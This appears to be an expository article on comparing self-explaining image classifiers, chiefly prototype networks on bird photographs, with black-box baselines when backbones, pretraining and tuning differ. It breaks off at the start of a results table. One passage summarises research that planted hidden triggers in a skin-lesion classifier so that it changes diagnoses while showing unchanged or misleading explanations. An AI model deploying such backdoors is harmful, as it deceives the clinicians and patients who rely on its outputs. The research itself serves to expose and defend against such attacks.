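# Comparing self-explaining models with black-box baselines when their architectures differ

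## What is being compared, and what a shared backbone controls for

A self-explaining model, also called intrinsically or inherently interpretable, is one whose explanation is part of the computation that produces its prediction. The usual alternative is to train a black box, a model too complicated for a person to follow, and explain it afterward with a separate method. Researchers disagree about whether self-explaining models are less accurate and whether their explanations are better, so they compare them with black-box baselines, models not designed to be interpretable. The two often use different networks, so a difference in score may come mostly from the networks rather than the explanations.

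### One classifier, two ways to explain it

ResNet-50, a fifty-layer convolutional network from 2015, is a common choice for identifying bird species from photographs. Nearly all of it is the backbone, which turns the input into features, here a grid of 7 by 7 positions with 2,048 numbers at each. The small part at the end, the head, turns the features into a prediction. It averages the features across the grid and multiplies the result by a table of learned weights, which gives one score, or logit, per species. The network predicts the species with the highest score. Two networks with the same architecture can still differ in their training recipe, which covers pretraining data, loss, augmentation, schedule and tuning.

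*Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (Camburu, 2020) defines a post-hoc explanation of an output, such as "clay-colored sparrow", as one produced by a separate method applied to a trained model whose weights no longer change. In vision, the explanation is usually an attribution map, which scores how much each part of the input contributed to a given output. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (Wang and Wang, 2022) gives a formal definition. If the classifier is a function f from d input numbers to c class scores, an attribution map for class i is a function from the same d numbers to d values, one for each input number. Some methods require these values to add up to the class score. Others return the gradient, which measures how sensitive the class score is to a small change in each pixel, and its values need not add up to that score. Two maps of one prediction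 can therefore disagree without either being wrong.

A self-explaining version of the same classifier might keep the backbone and replace the head. The new head compares positions in the feature grid with stored examples of bird parts, such as a typical sparrow's throat, and adds up the weighted similarities to get the species score. The similarities are the explanation, and the prediction depends on nothing else. The appeal is that intrinsic interpretability, according to *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa et al., 2026), guarantees an exact representation of the model's logic. In the bird classifier, the guarantee covers only the head, because the similarities do not explain the some fifty layers that produce the features being compared.

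Some researchers use "self-explaining" more loosely. Camburu counts any network with a built-in module that generates explanations as self-explanatory. She also showed that such networks can produce contradictory explanations, such as one that an image contains a dog and another that it does not, so explanations from inside a model still need checking.

### Three questions in one table

Readers may try to answer three questions from a results table that lists accuracy and explanation quality for both classifiers: how much accuracy the interpretable design loses, whether its explanations are more correct, and which complete system a user should choose. These questions require different controls.

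To measure how much accuracy a self-explaining design loses, a researcher should change only the design. *Can We Do Interpretable NLI with Graphs Based on Atomic Propositions?* (2026) provides a clear example from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. It defines the "price of interpretability" as the drop in accuracy when a small language model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, learns from graphs extracted from the sentences instead of from the sentences themselves. Both versions use the same backbone, optimiser and nominal number of epochs, and the paper disclaims any comparison with the state of the art. The control is still incomplete, because the baseline was trained once and the graph model three times, and the amount of training they completed also differed.

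The training recipe deserves as much attention as the backbone. *ResNet strikes back* (Wightman, Touvron and Jégou, 2021) treats accuracy as a function of architecture, training and measurement noise, and holds the architecture fixed. On ImageNet, the standard benchmark of photographs in a thousand categories, ResNet-50 reaches 75.3% accuracy with its original recipe and 80.4% with the paper's best one. That gain is about fifty times the standard deviation over a hundred random seeds, which was about 0.1 points. A self-explaining model trained with a modern recipe could therefore beat a baseline trained with an old one by several points, even if its self-explaining design contributed nothing.

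Giving both models the same training recipe does not fully fix this. Wightman and colleagues point out that the best recipe for one architecture may not be the best for another, so a shared recipe can favour one model. The deeper ResNet-152, for example, scored 81.8% with one of their ResNet-50 recipes and 82.4% after they strengthened the regularisation. A fair comparison requires equal tuning effort for both models, which is harder to document than a list of settings.

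Correctness, also called faithfulness, is how well an explanation reflects what the model does. Plausibility is how well it fits what people expect, and common measures don't separate the two. Wang and Wang showed this with a sparse linear classifier of handwritten digits, a model simple enough that each pixel's true attribution is known to be its weight times its value. They raised the weight of the top-left pixel by the same amount for every class, which changed no predictions and left accuracy at 79.51%. The Pointing Game counts how often the pixel with the largest attribution falls inside the annotated object. That pixel was now in an empty corner, so the model's score fell from 100% to 0%, even though its attributions were exact both before and after the change.

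Comparing correctness between models also requires a measure that means the same thing on each. A popular test deletes pixels in order of attribution and tracks the fall in the output. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024), in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, object that the result changes with the model's calibration (the scale on which it expresses confidence), even when the pixel ranking is no better. They used a rank correlation instead and found that correctness depends a good deal on the backbone. The same post-hoc methods gave more correct maps on VGG-16, an older and simpler network, than on ResNet-50, and less correct maps on the transformer ViT-B/16. Among ResNets, correctness fell as depth grew from 18 to 152 layers. If a self-explaining model runs on a shallower network than its baseline, part of its advantage may therefore come from the network.

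A user choosing a complete system has no reason to require a shared backbone. The comparison should keep the task, data, budget and audience equal, and let each candidate use whatever architecture suits it. John-Mathews (2021), in *Critical Empirical Study on Black-box Explanations in AI*, ran such a comparison with 400 people in France, who imagined that an algorithm had refused them a loan. One group of 100 saw the points system of a transparent logistic regression. Two other groups saw post-hoc explanations of a small neural network, and a fourth saw no explanation. The two models had about the same accuracy, and John-Mathews chose an applicant for whom both yielded the same post-hoc explanation, so that differences in how the models treated that applicant would not drive the answers.

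When participants predicted the outcome for a changed application, the transparent group got an average of 1.22 out of two questions right, compared with 0.80 for the group that saw feature importances, 0.56 for the group that saw "what if" explanations, and 0.78 for the group without any explanation. But when they judged whether a given feature had counted for or against the applicant, the group that saw feature importances scored 1.52 and the group that saw the transparent points system scored 1.36. These results are evidence about which combination of model and explanation serves a refused applicant. They cannot isolate the effect of making a neural network transparent, because no neural network in the study was transparent.

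### How far a design can share a backbone

Benchmark designers usually try to control for architecture with a shared-backbone rule, which requires every method to use the same backbone. *FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023), a benchmark of computer-drawn birds, uses "a ResNet-50 backbone, if applicable" for the self-explaining models. "If applicable" allows for exempt designs, which run on their own architecture because they cannot use the shared backbone. How much of the backbone a design can share depends on which part of the network it alters.

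Designs that replace the head can share the most with a black-box baseline. Prototype models such as ProtoPNet work like the bird classifier above. Concept models first predict named attributes, such as wing colour, and then use those to predict the species. Both kinds can use any backbone that supplies suitable features, and the natural baseline is the same backbone with its ordinary head. If training also updates the backbone, however, the two models share its architecture and initial weights but end up with different features.

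B-cos networks replace layers throughout the network with ones that push the weights to align with the input. The number of layers and the connections between them can stay the same as in ResNet-50, but the computation inside each layer changes. "Same backbone" is still a fair description, though in a weaker sense than when only the head is new.

BagNet computes features from small image patches separately and applies a linear classifier to each, so every patch makes its own contribution to the species score. An ordinary ResNet-50 mixes information from across the photograph before its features reach the head. Those features can't be used to explain the score patch by patch, so BagNet needs its own network.

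Decision trees and additive models, which sum one learned function per input variable, have no backbone. A researcher who compares them with a neural network can equalise little more than the data, the preprocessing and the tuning effort.

### Splitting a difference in score

Let s(A, ordinary) be the score of a black-box baseline on network A, and s(B, explainable) the score of a self-explaining model on network B, with comparable recipes. Adding and subtracting the score of an ordinary model on B gives

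s(B, explainable) − s(A, ordinary) = [s(B, ordinary) − s(A, ordinary)] + [s(B, explainable) − s(B, ordinary)].

The first bracket is the architecture effect, the part of the difference due to the network used. The second is the effect of the explainable design. If the training recipes also differ, the difference includes a third term for them. The score can be accuracy or a measure of correctness.

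The following accuracies are invented.

| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 80% | 85% |
| Self-explaining model | not trained | 82% |

A paper that reports only the 82% and the 80% ranks the self-explaining model first, by two points. That lead combines a five-point gain from the architecture with a three-point loss from the self-explaining design. The original comparison hides the loss, but on network B, where both kinds of model exist, the black-box model ranks first by three points.

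Filling the empty cell can show that the effect of the self-explaining design depends on the backbone. Suppose the self-explaining model reaches 79% on network A. The design then lowers the score by one point on A and three on B. Both figures are right, so there is no single effect to report, which is a reason to test on more than one backbone.

If a design exists only on a third network, C, and scores 70%, it trails the baseline's 80% on A by ten points. If an ordinary model on C would score x, the architecture effect is x − 80 and the design effect is 70 − x. The network accounts for eight of the ten lost points if x is 72, but only one if x is 79. Nobody has measured x, and every value of it fits the data. More test images or random seeds would make the estimate of the ten-point gap more precise, but they wouldn't show how much of it comes from the network and how much from the design.

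Another training run could not produce an "ordinary BagNet" for comparison, because BagNet's narrow field of view is what makes it explainable, and a version without that restriction would no longer be a BagNet. One can reasonably attribute the whole gap to the explainable design, since the restriction is the design. But one can't learn much from the gap about whether some other network with patch-level explanations would do better. Attributing the gap to the explainable design is harder to justify when comparing a decision tree with a neural network, because the two have no common starting point from which to count changes.

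### Why the size of the cost is in dispute

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) calls it a myth that interpretability necessarily reduces accuracy. Much of the argument rests on structured data with meaningful variables, where Rudin finds little difference between complex and simple classifiers after proper preprocessing. In a project to predict electrical failures in New York City, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, while interpreting the results and reprocessing the data improved them significantly. In criminal justice, a list of three if-then rules predicted re-arrest about as well as COMPAS, a proprietary score with more than 130 inputs. For images, Rudin cites a comparison on a shared backbone, in which prototype networks were roughly as accurate as the black boxes they were derived from.

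Rudin gives a general reason to expect models that are both accurate and interpretable. The argument uses what Rudin calls the Rashomon set, all the models whose accuracy on a given dataset is within some margin of the best. Finite data often cannot distinguish between many models that predict differently. If the Rashomon set is large and varied, it probably contains some simple models, which would be both accurate and interpretable. Rudin concedes that finding them can be computationally hard. The strength of the argument also depends on how large the set is in a particular domain.

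In *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, Gunning and Aha (2019) describe an "inherent tension" in which the most accurate methods are often the least explainable, and illustrate it with a graph they call notional. Rudin had criticised an earlier chart from the same programme for having no data behind it, and asked whether anyone would think it fair to compare CART, a decision-tree algorithm from 1984, with a deep network from 2018. That objection concerns the effect of architecture, combined with the effects of three decades of other progress. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a survey, still describes accuracy and explainability as generally moving in opposite directions.

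A better argument for a trade-off than the graph is based on expressivity. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (2026) calls one model more expressive than another if it can approximate at least every function that the other can. Interpretable models are less expressive because they rule out some functions, but this does not necessarily make them less accurate. Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, treat interpretability as a constraint on the set of models from which a learning algorithm may choose. The best model in a smaller set can be worse, but with limited data the algorithm is less likely to choose a bad one. According to *Disciplining Deliberation* (2024), the trade-off arises when no interpretable model lies within the set of accurate models. Rudin could accept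 this, since the disagreement is over how often that condition holds, which only comparisons can establish.

The results so far are mixed. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) reports that Johansson and colleagues, on 16 drug-research tasks, found opaque ensembles more accurate than interpretable models, but only by a limited amount. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.917 for its black box and 0.900 for an additive model. (AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one.) The paper treats this difference as a real loss in performance and recommends keeping the black box and explaining it afterwards. Since the two models have no architecture in common, the 0.017 gap is a difference between those two systems and should not be taken as a measure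 of how much performance interpretability sacrifices in general.

Regulation could come to depend on these accuracy comparisons. Rudin suggests banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker rule would require organisations to report the accuracy of interpretable alternatives alongside that of their own models. Under either rule, a black-box vendor would benefit if the interpretable alternative were badly tuned.

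### Deciding what counts as inherently interpretable

Exempting some designs from the shared backbone requires a test of which designs qualify. Merry, Riddle and Warren observe in *Explanation Beyond Intuition* (December 2025) that the prevailing test is "we know it when we see it", and they propose a replacement. They represent a model as a graph of operations and annotate its parts. Each annotation identifies part of the graph, states a hypothesis about what that part does, and gives evidence that the intended audience accepts, such as a derivation or an experiment that removes the part. Under their test, a model is inherently explainable if valid annotations cover every node, further annotations explain every combination of parts, and the topmost annotation covers the path from inputs to output.

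The requirement about combinations most often decides whether a model passes. In a regression with five variables, each coefficient has an obvious meaning and the five contributions add up, so the model passes. A regression with 10,000 variables satisfies the same formal conditions, but knowing that all 10,000 contributions add up gives most audiences no understanding, so the model probably fails unless someone can group the variables meaningfully. Decision trees pass if someone can state a hypothesis for each path. Dense neural networks generally fail, because even a tiny one with 336 connections has about 10^101 possible subsets of connections, and its structure doesn't show which subsets do something nameable. As a worked example, Merry and colleagues annotated PREDICT, a cardiovascular risk model with 12 predictors and 3 interaction terms. About a third of New Zealand's primary care practices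 use it.

The criterion is sufficient but not necessary, so failing it does not prove a model unexplainable, and a benchmark designer could not use it alone to exclude a design. Some designs would still be hard to fit to it. BagNet's final step, a sum over patches, is easy to annotate, but the deep network that scores each patch would need its own annotations, as would the backbone beneath a prototype head. Small additive models and trees, which have no backbone to share, meet the criterion most easily.

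## Prototype networks and their own backbones on bird photographs

The best-known prototype network is ProtoPNet, which Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, trained to recognise birds. Rudin, a co-author of that paper, bases her claim about images on this model. The usual test for prototype networks is CUB-200, a set of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species.

### How ProtoPNet reaches a prediction

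A photograph first passes through the convolutional layers of an ordinary network. Chen and colleagues used VGG-16, VGG-19, ResNet-34, ResNet-152 and two sizes of DenseNet, a network in which layers also receive the outputs of earlier layers directly. All started from weights pretrained on ImageNet. Two small added layers then reduce the features to 128, 256 or 512 numbers at each position of a 7 by 7 grid.

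A prototype is a learned list of numbers of the same length as the features at one position. Each species has ten, which makes 2,000 in all. If z stands for the features at one position and p for a prototype, their similarity is

log( (‖z − p‖² + 1) / (‖z − p‖² + ε) ),

where ‖z − p‖² is the squared distance between them and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The value is large when the two nearly coincide and falls towards zero as they move apart. ProtoPNet computes it at all 49 positions and keeps the highest, so a prototype of a sparrow's head can match wherever the head appears. In one example from the paper, a photograph of a clay-colored sparrow scores 3.954 against a prototype of that species' head and 1.447 against the head of a Brewer's sparrow. Those scores correspond to squared distances of about 0.02 and 0.31.

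The head multiplies the 2,000 similarities by a table of weights and adds up the results to get one logit per species. *This looks like what?* (2025), a survey of such models, calls this layer "a simple scoring sheet".

Training first updates the backbone and the prototypes together, with the head's weights fixed at 1 between a prototype and its own species and −0.5 between a prototype and every other species. With those weights, the match of 3.954 in the example adds 3.954 to the logit for clay-colored sparrow and subtracts 1.977 from every other logit. One extra loss term pulls the features of some part of each photograph towards a prototype of the correct species, and another pushes the features of every part away from the prototypes of other species.

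At this point a prototype is a list of numbers, with no picture to show a user. The next step, projection, replaces it with the features of the nearest patch in any training photograph of the same species. The model can then display that patch beside the matching part of a new photograph. Projection changes the model, and Willard and colleagues note that it can lower accuracy early in training. Chen and colleagues prove a limit on how much the correct species' logit can fall if projection moves the prototypes only slightly and certain other conditions hold. A final step adjusts only the head's weights, and the whole cycle can repeat.

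ProtoPNet's black-box counterpart uses the same convolutional layers with an ordinary head, and Chen and colleagues report comparable accuracy for the two. The match is not exact, because only ProtoPNet has two added layers and extra loss terms that shape its features.

### Accuracy on six backbones

In *This Looks Better than That*, Willard, Mokel and colleagues (2024) built ProtoPNeXt, a framework in which the backbone, prototype layer and head can each be swapped. They used it to find out why newer prototype models outscore ProtoPNet. Their main table reports accuracy on uncropped CUB-200 photographs for a black-box baseline and several prototype models on six backbones. The prototype models include Deformable ProtoPNet, whose prototypes have several parts that can shift to follow the bird's pose.

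The DenseNet and VGG headings in that table are almost certainly swapped. The table lists ProtoPNeXt at 74.1% on DenseNet-161 and 80.7% on VGG-19, but later tables in the same paper have those two numbers the other way round. The baselines also suggest a swap. The paper's ordinary DenseNet-161 beats its ordinary VGG-19 by 84.1% to 77.3% on Stanford Dogs, a set of photographs of dog breeds, but the table puts VGG-19 ahead by almost nine points on birds. The version below exchanges the headings. The ResNet figures are unaffected.

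| Backbone | Black-box baseline | ProtoPNet | Deformable ProtoPNet | ProtoPNeXt, chosen on validation data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | 76.0 | 72.4 | 76.8 | 74.4 |
| ResNet-50 | 78.7 | 81.1 | 86.4 | 86.4 |
| DenseNet-121 | 78.2 | 74.0 | 78.9 | 75.5 |
| DenseNet-161 | 80.0 | 75.4 | 80.8 | 80.7 |
| VGG-16 | 70.9 | 70.3 | 76.0 | 74.4 |
| VGG-19 | 71.3 | 72.6 | 76.1 | 74.1 |

Whether the prototype networks beat the baseline depends on the backbone. On ResNet-34, ProtoPNet trails the baseline by 3.6 points and ProtoPNeXt trails it by 1.6. On ResNet-50, ProtoPNet leads by 2.4 points and ProtoPNeXt by 7.7. Someone who tested only one of these backbones would therefore conclude that prototypes lower accuracy or that they improve it, depending on which backbone they chose.

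ProtoPNet trails the black-box baseline on four of the six backbones, while ProtoPNeXt leads on four. ProtoPNeXt's mean lead is 1.7 points, but it falls to 0.5 without ResNet-50. Deformable ProtoPNet leads on all six backbones, but by less than a point on three. The CUB-200 test set has about 5,800 photographs, so an accuracy near 80% has a standard error of about half a point, and leads of less than a point could be noise.

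### What the name of the backbone leaves out

ResNet-50 stands out in the table, possibly because of its pretraining. Willard and colleagues started their other backbones from ImageNet weights, but for ResNet-50 they used the same starting weights as ProtoTree, a prototype model with a decision tree as its head. Those weights were trained on iNaturalist, a large collection of photographs of wild plants and animals, including many birds.

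The paper doesn't report which weights the 78.7% baseline started from, but the scores suggest ImageNet. Moving from ResNet-34 to ResNet-50 raises the baseline by only 2.7 points, compared with 8.7 for ProtoPNet, 9.6 for Deformable ProtoPNet and 12.0 for ProtoPNeXt. It would be odd if a deeper network helped prototype models three or four times as much as ordinary ones. Weights already trained on birds would explain the difference if only the prototype models had them. In that case, much of the 7.7-point lead would come from the pretraining.

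Results on dogs are mixed evidence for this. ProtoPNeXt scored only 66.8% on dogs with ResNet-50 and 85.4% with DenseNet-161, the reverse of their order on birds. That fits the explanation, since ImageNet covers dog breeds in far more detail than iNaturalist does. But *Cosine Similarity is Almost All You Need (for Prototypical-Part Models)*, a 2026 follow-up by much the same group (Moffett, Willard and colleagues), reports in its appendix 84.7% on dogs for a ResNet-50 that it also describes as pretrained on iNaturalist. The earlier low score may therefore have had another cause, and an ordinary ResNet-50 trained from the iNaturalist weights would be a better test than either result.

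Models with the same backbone can also differ in whether their photographs were cropped. Chen and colleagues cropped each photograph to a box around the bird, while Willard and colleagues used whole photographs, which they describe as more challenging. This difference need not matter within one table, but it does when papers copy each other's results. *ProtoSolo* (2025) lists accuracies on CUB-200 of 79.2% for ProtoPNet, 82.2% for ProtoTree, 82.0% for PIP-Net (a later prototype model) and 83.4% for Deformable ProtoPNet, in a table with no column for the backbone. *Personalized Interpretability* (2025) repeats the first two figures and labels both as ResNet-50. But Chen and colleagues do not list ResNet-50 among their backbones, and Willard and colleagues report 81.1% for ProtoPNet on that network with uncropped photographs. The 79.2% probably comes from another backbone, cropped photographs,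 or both.

Xu-Darme, Varasse and colleagues (2024), in *CaBRNet, An Open-Source Library For Developing And Evaluating Case-Based Reasoning Models*, complain that comparisons in this field lack reproducibility and common standards. They also suggest that researchers can avoid retraining older models by quoting the accuracies in the original papers. This saves a lot of computing, but it is only safe if researchers report the backbone, pretraining and cropping along with each quoted figure. The 79.2% seems to have been quoted without at least one of these details.

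Some of the strongest published results come from ensembles. Chen and colleagues found that a single ProtoPNet was comparable in accuracy to its ordinary counterpart, and that several combined matched some of the best deep models of the time. An ensemble of five models with the same backbone needs about five times the computation of one, so its natural baseline is an ensemble of five ordinary networks.

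Choosing a model by its test accuracy also raises the reported score. Willard and colleagues report ProtoPNeXt's accuracy with models chosen on validation data and with models chosen on test data, because some earlier work had no separate validation split. Choosing on the test set adds between 0.2 and 2.1 points, about one on average. Even with this increase, ProtoPNeXt scores below the baseline on ResNet-34 (75.3% to 76.0%) and DenseNet-121 (77.6% to 78.2%). Carmichael, Lohit and colleagues (2024), in *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks*, also used a validation set instead of the test set during training, to correct the practice in ProtoPNet and models derived from it.

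Tuning is probably the largest inequality after pretraining. For each version of ProtoPNeXt on each backbone, Willard and colleagues ran an automated search for 12 computational days, or three calendar days with four models training in parallel. The search varied the learning rate, the length of the training phases, the number of prototypes and the weights of the extra loss terms. The baseline's scores are the same as those in the 2022 Deformable ProtoPNet paper, and Willard and colleagues describe no further tuning of it. An ordinary network also has a learning rate and a training schedule to tune, and ResNet-50 gained five points on ImageNet from a better training recipe in experiments by Wightman and colleagues.

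This makes the results on ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 more informative than those on the other four backbones, where ProtoPNeXt led. On these two, ProtoPNeXt trailed the baseline despite benefiting from the search. It was at some disadvantage because 10% of its training photographs were set aside for validation. Even so, tuning the baseline would most likely have widened these two gaps and narrowed ProtoPNeXt's leads on the other four backbones.

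### Cosine similarity and systematic tuning

Unequal tuning also affects comparisons among prototype models. Papers after ProtoPNet introduced new kinds of prototype, loss and head, and most reported higher accuracy. Willard and colleagues suspected that better tuning explained some of the gains. They gave the same search budget to three versions: the original ProtoPNet, which uses Euclidean distance; one changed only to use cosine similarity; and one with both cosine similarity and deformable prototypes. Cosine similarity depends on the angle between two vectors and ignores their lengths. Deformable ProtoPNet already used it, as did TesNet, a variant trained to make its prototypes point in different directions.

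On all six backbones, the cosine version with the first settings tried beat the best Euclidean model from the entire search. Deformable prototypes added little. On ResNet-50, the models chosen on validation data scored 86.4% without them and 85.5% with them. The largest difference on any backbone was 1.6 points, in favour of the models without them. With cosine similarity and careful tuning, the original ProtoPNet thus matched the 86.4% published for Deformable ProtoPNet.

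Moffett and colleagues extended the test to five designs on three backbones. One of the designs, ST-ProtoPNet, adds prototypes near the boundaries between species. The following accuracies, from the appendix, are on uncropped CUB-200 images for models chosen on validation data.

| Design | DenseNet-161, Euclidean | DenseNet-161, cosine | ResNet-50, Euclidean | ResNet-50, cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
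| ProtoPNet | 69.2 | 78.6 | 84.5 | 86.5 |
| TesNet | 74.0 | 77.4 | 86.3 | 86.2 |
| ST-ProtoPNet | 76.5 | 78.1 | 82.8 | 86.5 |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 50.0 | 76.9 | 76.3 | 86.1 |
| ProtoTree | 40.5 | 64.2 | 73.6 | 82.5 |

With cosine similarity on ResNet-50, the four designs other than ProtoTree score within 0.4 points of each other. The search also reverses the established ranking of ProtoTree and ProtoPNet on that backbone. ProtoTree leads by 82.2% to 81.1% in the figures that Willard and colleagues collected, but ProtoPNet leads by four points after equal tuning with cosine similarity.

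Geometry explains part of cosine similarity's advantage over ordinary distance. If two vectors a and b both have length 1 and the angle between them is θ, then ‖a − b‖² = 2 − 2 cos θ, so either distance or angle determines the other. Moffett and colleagues therefore tried Euclidean distance on vectors rescaled to length 1. ProtoPNet rose to 77.8% on DenseNet-161 and 85.8% on ResNet-50, within a point of the cosine version. On VGG-19 it reached only 67.3%, compared with 73.4% for cosine similarity and 69.2% for ordinary distance, so rescaling explains most of the advantage but not all.

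The fixed budget exaggerates the effect of cosine similarity on some backbones. On DenseNet-161, the tuned Euclidean ProtoPNet scores 69.2%, compared with 75.4% in the earlier table (with its headings corrected). Cosine similarity therefore gains 9.4 points over the retuned model but 3.2 over the older result. Moffett and colleagues used training epochs a tenth as long as the original ones, and they think the longer schedule had probably helped Euclidean models. They did not fully optimise the designs, and they present the results as a measure of how easily each one trains.

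The finding undermines any black-box comparison that uses an old ProtoPNet score, because that score may understate what the design can do. It also makes an untuned baseline harder to defend, since if a few days of search can erase most of the differences between published prototype models, a similar search might well change the ordinary networks' scores by several points too. The appendix's tables compare prototype models only with each other, so they don't show how large that change would be.

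### Tuning for better prototypes as well

Willard and colleagues then repeated the search with a different target, the product of accuracy and a prototype score. The score averages three measures, each between 0 and 1. Consistency is high if a prototype always matches the same part of the bird, and stability is high if small random changes to the photograph do not change its matches. Sparsity is higher for models with fewer prototypes. When each prototype covers a single grid position, as in ProtoPNet, sparsity equals the number of species divided by the number of prototypes.

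On ResNet-50, this search raised the prototype score from 67.6 to 81.4 out of 100 and lowered accuracy from 86.4% to 86.2%. The score rose by 13.6 points on DenseNet-161 and 13.0 on VGG-19, while accuracy fell by 1.5 and 0.6 percentage points, respectively. With deformable prototypes, the score rose in every case, by 2.8 to 15.9 points, and accuracy changed by between −0.7 and +1.3 percentage points. According to the follow-up's appendix, there was room for improvement because many models had similar accuracy but very different prototype scores, with sparsity varying most.

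The ResNet-50 model from the joint search has 253 prototypes for 200 species, a sparsity of 0.79. With the original setting of ten prototypes per species, sparsity would be 0.1, although projection often places several prototypes on the same patch, leaving fewer distinct ones. A person could look through all 253 in an afternoon, which makes the model easier to interpret. But the 0.2-point loss on ResNet-50 is the accuracy lost by making prototypes tidier within one family of models, and is little guide to how much would be lost by using prototypes instead of a black box.

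None of the three measures tests correctness. Consistency and stability describe how a prototype behaves across photographs, but don't check whether the highlighted patch contains what produced the match. In the user study by Moffett and colleagues, participants found the matches of cosine models more similar than those of Euclidean models by a ratio of 3 to 2, but this is evidence of plausibility rather than correctness.

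### Later evaluations and newer backbones

*Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller, 2025) introduces a library called QuanProto and applies 22 measures of explanation quality to ProtoPNet, ProtoPool and PIP-Net. ProtoPool lets species share prototypes. PIP-Net (2023) uses each channel of the backbone's feature grid as a prototype instead of having separate prototype vectors, and trains the channels to respond alike to two altered views of the same patch.

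All three models in that evaluation have convolutional backbones, but ProtoPNet and ProtoPool add layers to theirs and PIP-Net does not. Schlinge and colleagues left out transformers because implementations of the visualisation methods were lacking and the multi-label task would have required complex changes. As well as birds and cars, they used a set of animal photographs, which they divided so that training and test backgrounds differed, making the test harder for a model that had learned to recognise habitats.

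One of their tests examines ProtoPNet's pictures. The original method enlarges the 7 by 7 grid of similarities to the size of the photograph, as if each grid position depended only on the patch beneath it. Schlinge and colleagues instead traced each similarity back through the backbone to the pixels, added noise outside the highlighted box, and measured how much the similarity changed. If the box contains everything that affects the similarity, the change should be small.

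The evaluation compares prototype networks only with each other, so it does not change the gap to black boxes that Willard and colleagues report. Willard and colleagues write that several prototype models have matched or beaten black boxes, while Schlinge and colleagues consider the challenge of building truly interpretable models with comparable accuracy unresolved. The more cautious statement is easier to support because the measured gap depends so much on the backbone and its pretraining.

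Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Birds look like cars*, tested whether an accurate prototype model must have meaningful prototypes. They used ProtoViT, a prototype model with a CaiT vision transformer backbone, and changed the projection step. Projection normally moves each prototype to a patch from a photograph of the right species, but they moved each one to the closest patch in photographs of cars. The resulting model identified bird species with 85% accuracy, even though its explanations were based on resemblance to pieces of cars.

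The similarities to car patches add up to the score, but a person can't see why a bird and part of a car should have similar features. Chen and colleagues' projection accepts only patches of the same species, so it would not produce such a model by accident, and Baniecki and Biecek assume an attacker with full access to the model and data. Their result still shows that high accuracy is poor evidence that the pictures explain anything, even when the head works as designed.

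They also planted hidden triggers in a PIP-Net that classified skin lesions as benign or malignant with 85% accuracy. They used backbones such as ConvNeXt, a more recent convolutional network. The trigger changed the diagnosis, and the model could either keep showing its original explanation or show a misleading new one. Neither experiment measures how much accuracy a model loses by using prototypes.

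Prototype models have moved to stronger backbones. *Interpretable Image Classification via Non-parametric Part Prototype Learning* (2025) obtains its prototypes by clustering features from foundation models. These are large vision networks trained on broad collections of images, and many are transformers that learn without labels. The method aims for more varied prototypes, since older models often learn several that show the same part of the bird. *ProtoQuant* (2026) learns prototypes without updating the backbone, and its tests include ImageNet as well as birds and cars.

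A higher score from a self-explaining model on a pretrained transformer can't be fairly compared with the old ResNet-50 baseline's 78.7%, because an unknown share of the gain would come from the transformer and its pretraining. The matching baseline is an ordinary linear head on the same transformer. If the backbone stays frozen for both, the two heads receive identical features, which rules out the differences in pretraining and backbone training that make the ResNet-50 result hard to interpret. KMEx allows this comparison because it is a self-explaining classifier that runs on a frozen black-box encoder.

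## KMEx: a self-explaining classifier on a frozen black-box encoder

KMEx, short for K-Means Explainer, turns a trained black box into a prototype model without retraining the network. Gautam, Boubekki and colleagues proposed it in *Prototypical Self-Explainable Models Without Re-training* (2023) as both a practical method and a baseline for other self-explaining models. KMEx and its black box have the same encoder (or backbone) architecture and weights, which is the strictest match possible.

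### Replacing the head after training

KMEx discards the black box's head and runs the training images through the encoder, which in ResNet-34 reduces each image to 512 numbers. It then uses k-means to group the encoded images of each class into a chosen number of clusters. K-means alternates between assigning every image to the nearest cluster centre and moving each centre to the average of its images. The final centres are the prototypes. KMEx gives a new image the class of the nearest prototype and illustrates that prototype with the closest training image. The only extra setting to tune is the number of prototypes per class.

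The new head is mathematically close to the old one. For image features z and a prototype p,

‖z − p‖² = ‖z‖² − 2 z·p + ‖p‖².

The term ‖z‖² is the same for every prototype, so the nearest prototype is the one with the largest value of z·p − ‖p‖²/2, a linear score with p as its weights. With one prototype per class, KMEx is a linear head whose weights come from averaging the training features. With five per class, it takes the highest of five linear scores for each class. If the original training separated the classes well, changing the head should reduce accuracy only slightly.

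### Accuracy on seven datasets

Gautam and colleagues compared KMEx with ProtoPNet and two other self-explaining models, FLINT and ProtoVAE. *A Framework to Learn with Interpretation* (Parekh, Mozharovskyi and d'Alché-Buc, 2020) introduced FLINT, which trains an ordinary network, the predictor, together with a second model, the interpreter. The interpreter takes some of the predictor's hidden layers as input, computes a small set of attributes, and adds them up with learned weights to get its own class scores. Extra loss terms train it to match the predictor's output, to use few attributes per image, and to keep enough information for a decoder to rebuild the image. Gautam and colleagues scored the interpreter because only its predictions follow from the attributes. A FLINT user could still act on the predictor's output, which may be more accurate.

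*ProtoVAE* (Gautam, Boubekki and colleagues, 2022) uses a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a slightly noisy code and reconstructs the image from it. The model compares the code with its prototypes and passes the similarities to a linear head. Its loss draws the codes towards prototypes of the correct class and keeps the prototypes within a class distinct. The decoder can turn each prototype into an image, though often a blurry one.

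The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over five runs. The models had five prototypes per class, or 20 for CelebA, where the task is to classify faces as male or female. ProtoPNet averaged its features over the grid, so its prototypes represented whole images instead of parts. An asterisk marks results where ProtoVAE used its own small encoder.

| Dataset | ResNet-34 | KMEx | FLINT | ProtoPNet | ProtoVAE |
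|---|---|---|---|---|---|
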